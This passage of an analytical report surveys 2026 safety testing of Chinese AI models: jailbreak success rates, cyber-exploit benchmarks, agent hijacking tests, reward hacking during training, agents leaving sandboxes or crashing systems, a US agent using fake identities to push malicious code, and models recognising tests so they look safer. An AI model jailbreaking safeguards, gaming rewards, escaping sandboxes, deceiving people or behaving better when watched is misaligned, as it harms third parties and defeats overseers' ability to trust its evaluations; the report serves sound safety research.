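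DeepSeek's response to that result was a "risk control system" around the model. It does not protect people who download the weights and run the model themselves. Lingua Sinica doubts that the system works well even on DeepSeek's website, where Lingua Sinica's staff quickly got past the safeguards.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation did not mention any safety evaluations. Transformer took this as a sign that the company had not tested the model before release, but allowed that it might have kept the results private. DeepSeek had already run and published safety tests, so lack of expertise is not a convincing explanation. The inconsistency suggests that publishing safety results is not a fixed step in its release process.

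Moonshot began its best-known internal review only after outside researchers got Kimi models to answer questions about assassinations and biological weapons. Such a review can improve the next model, but Moonshot would have had to find the problem before release to be ready.

Moonshot measures some dangerous abilities, including the jump in hacking skill between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Such a jump is both a safety warning and a selling point. A framework with thresholds would have required Moonshot to decide beforehand what score would lead it to withhold the weights.

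Z.ai has recently gone further than its Chinese rivals. Its hosted services run a separate program that screens for harmful cyber requests and a monitor that checks GLM-5.3's reasoning. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with cyber defence and education. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told staff the company planned to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.5 billion), on mechanistic interpretability, research into how a model's internal workings produce its answers.

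Inferential Gap presents the letter and the GLM-5.3 release as a sign of real change at Z.ai, which had not always kept its promises. It suggests checking this by looking at what Z.ai discloses about its safety tests when it publishes the weights, and at whether the company hires many interpretability researchers. The release is stronger evidence than the letter because it changed how people got access to a model, while the letter describes money that Z.ai has yet to spend.

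Employees could also reveal whether a company follows its own procedures, but Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy and withhold details of their internal tests. Most Western companies do little better on whistleblowing. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy.

### The objection to a "Western lens"

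Chinese firms reply to such criticism that outsiders should not judge them by Western standards. They have a point about disclosure. US developers publish system cards partly because they largely regulate themselves. Chinese developers give test results to a regulator that can delay a launch, so they may see little need to publish for foreign readers as well. Some of the index's indicators also suit Western companies better, such as reporting to a process run by the G7, which China does not belong to.

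The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a guide to China's laws and standards in each area. Its panel also included Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. If anything, the correction helped the Chinese companies. The institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

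The objection is weakest in the areas where Chinese companies get their lowest grades. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen does not depend on where it was built, and companies do not have to address that ability in their private reports to the CAC.

Chinese developers also earn a growing share of their revenue outside China, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya that runs a Chinese model cannot read the developer's filing, and the CAC did not review the model on its behalf.

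These standards come from China as well as the West. The 17 signatories promised red-teaming and transparency in a Chinese document, and a Chinese state-backed laboratory helped write a framework that would block the release of any model above the framework's red line. Experts including Alibaba and DeepSeek staff called in *Science* for Chinese developers to give more transparent evidence of their safety measures.

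## What outside testers find about misuse safeguards

Outside testers can examine models whose developers publish little about safety. In 2026, they found that leading Chinese models refused most openly harmful requests but often complied when testers used a jailbreak or left out the harmful purpose. Safeguards have improved since 2025, more at some companies than at others. The models have also become more capable of harm, so better safeguards have not necessarily reduced risk.

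### The joint US-UK evaluation of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking abilities. They compared K3 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model best at hacking as of June, and with the strongest closed US models.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to write code that exploits it. The model earns more credit as it moves from crashing V8 to reading and changing memory, and finally to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

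The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
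| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts for the two best |

Kimi K3's single complete attack matters more than its average suggests, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in attack route. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

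In a preliminary evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. To measure the US models' full abilities, the testers switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions, so the evaluation does not show whether those versions would have refused. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and the evaluation did not cover biological or chemical misuse.

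Moonshot published K3's weights four days after these results appeared. By the readiness standard, this was too early with respect to cyber misuse, since two governments had just reported that the safeguards allowed offensive work. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity firm, also reported that K3 had escaped a sandbox belonging to the UK institute, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

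### How GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek handle risky requests

GLM-5.2's answers depended heavily on whether a request stated a harmful purpose. CAISI gave it 30 cyberattack questions that made a malicious or unauthorised purpose clear. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without saying that anyone will misuse it, and the model never refused.

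A real attacker has little reason to announce a crime, so the second result is better evidence about cyber misuse. But people who defend networks also build exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous, and a model that refuses all such work is less useful to them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark.

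GLM-5.2 was better at withholding answers to sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much worse than the US models. It answered more of the questions than the US models, and in more detail. The benchmark did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer counted against a model as much as an accurate one.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US ones.

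The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused narrow cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but testers easily got past these refusals. V4 Pro was less capable at hacking than GLM-5.2, though, and on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was already seven months old and had never been among the best at cyber tasks.

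V4 Pro's low price partly offsets that weakness. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, at the developers' listed prices. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help if V4 Pro fails by chance, but not if there is a step it cannot do.

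### How Concordia AI's risk index works

Government testers usually examine one model at a time, while Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform applies the same benchmarks to models from 15 developers in China, the United States and elsewhere. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes the platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025.

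The platform uses capability benchmarks, which measure what a model knows or can do, and safety benchmarks, which measure whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly.

| Benchmark | Type | What it measures | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Capability | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Capability | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
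| CyBench | Capability | Solving hacking challenges | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| BioLP-Bench | Capability | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Safety | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused over 80% of requests; 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Safety | Refusing harmful chemical requests | 30% of models refused over 80% of requests; 25% refused under 40% |
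| StrongReject | Safety | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Safety | Honesty, as an early warning of loss of control | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score, and uses them to calculate a risk index for each of the four areas. The index rises with greater capability and falls with better safety, so a weak model with poor safeguards can have a lower index than a strong model with fairly good ones.

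The index can also rise while safeguards improve. The example below uses invented scores and an invented formula, which multiplies the capability score by the share of safety points the model did not earn.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 40 | 80 |
| Safety score | 60 | 70 |
| Calculation | 40 × 0.40 | 80 × 0.30 |
| Risk index | 16 | 24 |

The newer model has better safeguards, but its index is 50% higher because its capability has doubled. Its safety score would have to reach 80 to bring the index back to 16.

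If a developer or regulator set a warning level at an index of 20, the newer model would cross it despite its better safeguards. That would be a reason to examine the model more closely, but it would not show that an attack has become possible. The warning level would also differ from the red lines in the Shanghai framework, and benchmark scores alone cannot show that a model has crossed one of those.

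### The trend from late 2025 to July 2026

In the 2025 report, the highest index that any model had reached rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This all-time high cannot fall, even if newer models are safer.

The results for individual model families are more useful, and they differ clearly among Chinese companies. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier at first, but their indices for cyber, biological and chemical risks later fell. The biological risk index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Among US models, the GPT and Claude families' indices stayed low in every area, but the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok rose sharply.

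Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but were about as safe. Developers had made their models much more useful to attackers without making them correspondingly harder to misuse.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by the first quarter of 2026, misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. When Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both reports can be right if capability grew faster than safeguards improved, as the worked example shows.

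The size of the July increase is hard to interpret because the version changed. If the new version had harder safety questions, a model's index could rise without any change in the model. If those questions cut the newer model's safety score in the example from 70 to 40, its index would double from 24 to 48. The severalfold rise measures a change in the models only if Concordia AI also scored the older ones with version 2.0.

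Government tests support the finding that risk rose, at least for cyber risks. Kimi K3 got six steps further into the simulated network than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only a month earlier. But this comparison cannot confirm that risk rose severalfold, and it does not cover biology or chemistry.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 analysis

Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its risk analysis in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) assessed 13 models, including eight from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, but none from DeepSeek.

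The researchers used hacking challenges to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker, and 32 simulated environments to test whether it could carry out a cyberattack alone. In the challenges, the models quickly solved problems of low or medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their mistakes.

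Liu and colleagues also found that models with better general reasoning tended to be better at hacking. Developers may therefore make a model more dangerous without trying to improve its cyber skills, so they would need to repeat their cyber tests after any large improvement in reasoning.

The laboratory stopped adding models at the end of January, before the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. By July, K3 had completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The two sets of tests differ, but planning over many steps was no longer the barrier it had been in February.

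The 2026 edition updates its tests of cyberattacks, manipulation, deception and two kinds of uncontrolled AI activity, but not its biological and chemical tests. The laboratory's yellow-line finding for those two areas still rests on models from 2025.

### Jailbreak results by developer

In the US government's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests using public jailbreaks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. US models did so in 5% to 12%. The US models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If the 5% to 12% range covers gpt-oss, open release alone cannot explain DeepSeek's poor result.

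Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards are strong against direct requests but very weak against at least one attack. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. K3.1 Pro came out the next month. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI found that the model gave harmful help in response to only 0.3% of direct requests. With a single reusable jailbreak, the figure rose to up to 99.4%, and the attack worked for chemical, biological and cyber requests. The researchers published their results four days after Moonshot released the weights.

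A model that refuses 99.7% of direct requests would clear a 95% pass mark like the one in China's filing standard, but it could still help almost anyone who has found the right jailbreak.

DeepSeek's safeguards have improved but still weaken badly under attack. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version, but that its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses.

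| Model | Tester | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 models | CAISI, 2025 | Public jailbreaks | Harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Best of 30 public jailbreaks | Still refused most malicious cyber requests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Struppek and colleagues, November 2026 | One reusable jailbreak | Harmful answers rose from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% |
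| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | Concordia AI, November 2026 | Jailbreaks adapted to the model | Safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points |

These results can't be used to rank the companies, because the attacks differed in strength. Developers can train a model to resist public jailbreaks, so GLM-5.2's good result against known attacks doesn't show that it would resist one designed for it. Public jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. DeepSeek's result may look worse partly because Concordia AI used stronger attacks.

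The platform's 2025 StrongReject results are easier to compare because it tested every model with the same 31 methods. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. No Chinese developer's models did, and neither did Google's, Meta's or xAI's, if the platform tested them.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's limited abilities reduce the harm a successful jailbreak can do. According to Concordia AI, the August version can help people find and exploit software flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. In all five areas Concordia AI tested, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models.

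The same assessment tested harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's August version refused much more often than its predecessor to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly less often than the other models compared, which were two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Hosted services, downloaded weights and language

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails and found that the guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with the guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

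CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with US models mixes these two situations. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but reached the US models through cloud services with their filters switched on. The results fairly represent what each country's developers make available, since an attacker can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude. They are a less reliable guide to Z.ai's hosted service, and they may also understate the danger from downloaded copies, because CAISI left GLM-5.2's learned refusals in place.

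Kimi K3 is harder to excuse on these grounds. The first results of the joint evaluation came out before Moonshot released the weights, so the testers were probably using a hosted version. If so, K3 helped with offensive cyber work when Moonshot could still have added filters or closed accounts.

Language can also change a model's answers. CAISI's 2025 tests found that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic. The difference shows that a result in one language may not hold in another, although it concerns political content and does not show that the model's refusals of weapons requests vary in the same way. A developer or tester would have to repeat misuse tests in the languages people use, especially for models with customers around the world.

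Concordia AI found that V4 Pro often recognised that it was being tested, particularly on benchmarks about shutdown and misaligned agents. This casts more doubt on those results than on the jailbreak results, because harmful help given during a test is still evidence that the model's safeguards can fail.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI. Its 2025 evaluation followed from a US plan requiring federal testing of Chinese frontier models. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That political purpose could influence which models CAISI tests and which findings it emphasises. However, its GLM-5.2 report included favourable results, such as the model's resistance to hijacking, and described its methods in enough detail for others to repeat some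 of the tests.

Britain's interests differ somewhat from America's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that banning Chinese open-weight models would hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest US developers' fees. It cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It also treats the UK institute's technical credibility as a national asset that exaggerated findings would damage. The institute's involvement therefore makes the Kimi K3 evaluation harder to dismiss as a product of American competition with China.

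DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro. They agreed on the fee in advance, and Concordia AI says DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. But a company can still choose which model to have tested and when, and a consultancy may want to be hired again. The published report nevertheless includes some very unflattering results, including the large drop under jailbreaks.

The assessment also came too late to meet the readiness standard. Concordia AI published it on 26 November, more than three months after the release of the version it tested. It provides public results for DeepSeek on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis had found that, as of mid-September, no major Chinese developer had published results on all three for a frontier text model.

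Other Chinese developers besides DeepSeek have brought in outsiders. Tencent worked with two testing firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, on its Hy4 model, and Z.ai worked with Concordia AI in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Outside review may be becoming normal among these companies, but these arrangements do not by themselves show what the testers were free to examine or publish.

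Fangcun AI also tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without funding, free computing power or special access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, though these measured agent behaviour more than resistance to misuse. The results give some independent support to Concordia AI's view that DeepSeek's safety work has improved.

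The main weakness that testers found is that jailbreaks can get Chinese models to give harmful help. A US government centre, a Beijing consultancy paid by DeepSeek and researchers at FAR.AI all found this, so the testers' funding and nationality do not explain it. CAICT, a Chinese state institute, had found the same problem in open coding models in 2025.

Coverage remains uneven, however. The most detailed misuse tests of 2026 covered models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose weights anyone can download. Shanghai AI Laboratory included one of ByteDance's Doubao models in its February analysis, but hosted models are harder for outsiders to examine closely. As a result, the public knows less about the safeguards on Doubao, China's most widely used chatbot, than about the safeguards on several models with far fewer users.

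## Deception and unsanctioned actions by Chinese agents

An agent can act outside its instructions even when its user means no harm. In 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi reported that their agents had cheated during training, and some of DeepSeek's also damaged the systems they ran on. The most serious incidents made public so far involve US models, but US developers and British testers have disclosed more about such incidents than Chinese developers have.

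### How training can reward cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in an unintended way. Colville gives an example from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for the points it scored. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

Coding agents can learn to cheat in much the same way, as Alibaba's Qwen team describes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Developers take a public software project, restore the code to its state before a bug was fixed, and ask the agent to fix the bug. If the repaired code passes automated tests, the agent earns a reward, and training makes the steps it took more likely in future. The tests check only the final code, so an agent that copied the original fix from the internet earns the same reward as one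 that worked it out.

The Qwen team found that one model had retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of its attempts. But 72% of the attempts that used a retrieved solution passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. Since copying earned the reward more often, further training would tend to make copying more common.

The same process can teach an agent to get around restrictions, even if it has no general desire to escape or deceive. If developers block the internet and one attempt in a thousand finds another way to the answer, that attempt earns the reward too. The Qwen team regards reward hacking as an unavoidable result of long training against an imperfect measure, and concludes that developers have to keep improving their checks as models improve.

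### What the technical papers report

DeepSeek has disclosed the most. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the company trains and tests its agents. A single unit of the platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. Agents searched the platform's files for leftover answers, tried to forge requests from users and, in one attempt to get past new access controls, corrupted a file system so badly that it shut down.

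Other damage was accidental. One agent crashed the core of the operating system while searching through files. Another crashed its own machine by running attack commands on it instead of on the practice target.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents "frequently" attempted reward hacking or accidentally crashed their environments, and that some exploited recently disclosed software flaws. Colville summarises the Chinese papers as describing agents that used network access their sandboxes already allowed, but the exploits DeepSeek describes go further than that. Colville found no paper that disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organisation.

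Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, reports similar cheating in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its agents looked up published fixes or downloaded newer versions of the software they were repairing. According to Colville, Z.ai has also reported agents using their sandboxes' network access to look for answers on code-sharing sites such as GitHub.

Moonshot and MiniMax have disclosed less. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot trained K3's agents in 51 million sandboxes and published the code that runs them. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, and attributed this to more capable agents exploring more aggressively. Colville points out that Moonshot did not mention K3's tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers. He considers MiniMax the most opaque of these developers. MiniMax has written about reward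 hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not about whether its agents tried to leave their sandboxes.

This silence is not good evidence that MiniMax's agents behave better. It could mean that the company saw no such attempts, did not look for them or chose not to publish what it found.

### Countermeasures and how well they work

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi try to remove answers from the training environment and restrict access to the internet. DeepSeek gives each sandbox a list of permitted connections and limits which files an agent can open. If an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and sends a warning signal to the training system. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls solve only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour. They measured the platform's speed and memory use, but not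 how much cheating the controls prevented.

Before training began, Xiaomi used a separate "hack agent" to look for ways to cheat. Its engineers closed each loophole the agent found and reran the agent until it found none in any environment. During training, an automated grader cancelled the reward for any confirmed hack. Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout.

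An outside audit gives some reason to doubt that this screening was complete. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a separate training project, reports that about a fifth of MiMo coding tasks (519 of 2,698) still had the solution in the project's main code. The leak may have come from how the tasks were packaged for outside use, so the finding does not prove that Xiaomi's own models had access to the answers during training. The audit also shows that cleaning up an environment once is not enough. After the auditors removed later code changes from a different set of tasks, agents still fetched the original project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions.

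Alibaba's Qwen team used a monitor that reviewed everything an agent did during an attempt, including its commands and network connections. When the monitor detected a suspicious shortcut, the agent received a penalty. The team then used three coding benchmarks to compare models trained with and without the monitor.

| Average across the three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
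| Attempts that the monitor flagged | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Attempts that passed the tests but were flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Attempts that passed the tests and were not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored model cheated much less and solved more tasks honestly. However, the Qwen team used the same monitor to penalise cheating during training and to identify it in the results. Any success that relied on a shortcut the monitor could not recognise would appear in the table as honest. The team tried to reduce this risk by having another agent look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor's list. The experiment used a version of Qwen-Turbo, not Alibaba's flagship model.

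These results also show that developers have a commercial reason to prevent reward hacking, since a model that copies answers learns less about programming. They will probably keep working on it even if no rule requires it. But they have less commercial reason to prevent misconduct that harms other people and leaves the agent's scores unchanged.

Many of the controls also exist only on the developer's training platform. A company that downloads a model's weights does not get DeepSeek's file restrictions or lists of permitted connections. Penalties during training can change the model itself, as can Xiaomi's use of training examples in which the model identifies that it has started to cheat and corrects its reasoning. These changes remain in the weights when someone else runs the model.

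### Comparing Chinese and US models

In late September 2026, Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a comparison of Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. According to Colville, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but it reported that its own model, Qwen3.8, also tried. The researchers did not measure whether any of the attempts succeeded, so the comparison shows only which models were more willing to leave.

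*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) allows a more precise comparison of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 89 tasks in which an agent can cheat by using hidden solutions or reading the tests. The researchers varied the instructions and counted how often each model cheated.

| Instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting with the most cheating | 30 of 87 runs (34.5%) | 40 of 89 runs (44.9%) |
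| Model told not to read the restricted folder | 0 of 88 runs | 4 of 88 runs (4.5%) |

GLM-5.2 cheated at least as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in all five settings, but a ten-point gap on fewer than 90 tasks could be due to chance. The instructions affected cheating much more than the choice of model did. A clear prohibition stopped GPT-5.6 Sol completely and GLM-5.2 almost completely. In one of the remaining cases, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule banned reading the files but not running them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied a file from the restricted folder despite the same instruction, so this behavior is not unique to Chinese models.

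### Kimi K3 and the British incident

Frontier Security used Inspect, AISI's free testing tool, to build the sandbox that Kimi K3 reportedly escaped in August. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* wrongly attributed the sandbox to AISI.

*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that K3 discovered it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and searched them for solutions. Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access. AISI called Frontier's account inaccurate and irresponsible, because users of Inspect are responsible for configuring it. K3 therefore used a connection the testers had left open by mistake, which is a much weaker sign of danger than breaking through a working barrier.

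AISI had a more serious incident of its own between 25 and 28 July 2026, when agents based on two US models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 such actions in ten of the runs.

| | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Frontier Security | AISI | AISI |
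| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Open on purpose |
| Total runs | Not given | 43 | 35 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | At least 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Number of unsanctioned actions | Not given | 17 | 2 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent used fake identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs.

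The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the intended limits. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

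K3's conduct was milder than that of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which left test environments and hacked real companies (The Next Web, 2026). K3 copied answers but attacked nobody. Frontier replied to this comparison that those models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards, while anyone can download K3. That is a good reason to take K3's behaviour seriously. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also suggested that K3 lacked internal guardrails that other models have. The test is weak evidence for this, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took forbidden shortcuts in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* when its instructions were looser.

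Nobody can calculate how often K3 behaves this way without knowing how many runs there were. Even a reliable rate would not be directly comparable with Mythos 5's nine out of 43 runs, because the two models had different tasks, tools and opportunities.

### Why evaluation awareness weakens pre-release tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is in ordinary use.

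Suppose a model takes forbidden actions in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 60% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see forbidden actions in only 4% of tests (10% × 0.4). A regulator that allowed up to 5% would approve the model, although its rate in ordinary tasks is twice the limit. Running the test thousands more times would only measure the 4% more precisely.

Testers can sometimes correct for this by reading the model's written reasoning and excluding the tests it recognised. In the example, they would find the true rate of 10% in the remaining tests. But this works only if the written reasoning shows every time the model recognises a test and the remaining tests resemble ordinary use.

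Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, measured evaluation awareness with a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, which places a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports the results.

| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
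| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

A low score does not mean that a model is safer. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's score to weaker reasoning. V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it recognised the fictional scenarios, but it did not act on this consistently. If the researchers are right, the model's awareness could rise as DeepSeek improves its reasoning. A high score does not prove bad intentions either, because a model might treat an obviously invented scenario as a story.

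The Next Web argues that evaluation awareness undermines China's filing system. Such awareness probably matters more for tests of agents than for the current content tests. An elaborate story about an AI facing shutdown is easier to recognise as a test than a single question about politics, which looks much like something a user would ask. The problem will grow if regulators start testing agents for loss of control, as the draft mandatory standard on agent safety might require.

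It also affects any country that relies on pre-release tests, including the United States and Britain. Regulators can partly compensate by monitoring hosted models after launch, but they cannot monitor downloaded copies in the same way.

### Do Chinese developers lag?

The evidence does not show that Chinese models are clearly more prone to deception or unsanctioned action. GLM-5.2 cheated somewhat more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3 tried hardest to leave its sandbox in Alibaba's comparison. But Claude had the highest evaluation awareness in Neo's test, and US models were responsible for the most serious known incidents. The US models' results may partly reflect greater capability, since a weaker model may be unable to recognise a test or carry out a long deception. If so, Chinese models could develop the same problems as they catch up.

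Chinese developers measure reward hacking during training. Alibaba and Xiaomi have published rates, and DeepSeek has described its failures in detail. They have published much less about how their finished models behave, although Alibaba's September comparison is an exception. The results on Kimi models came from Neo in Singapore and Frontier in the United States, not Moonshot. DeepSeek, however, paid for Concordia AI's assessment, which also reported evaluation awareness. Concordia AI found that safety against loss of control had stagnated by early 2026, which makes the lack of published tests matter more.

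Chinese developers' technical responses look serious where cheating interferes with training, but their public responses are weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of several incidents involving their agents, although the public first learned of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on Kimi K3's behaviour in the Frontier test. Moonshot had already published K3's weights by the time Frontier reported that behaviour in August, so it could fix the problem only in later models.

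## Open weights and safeguards that can be removed

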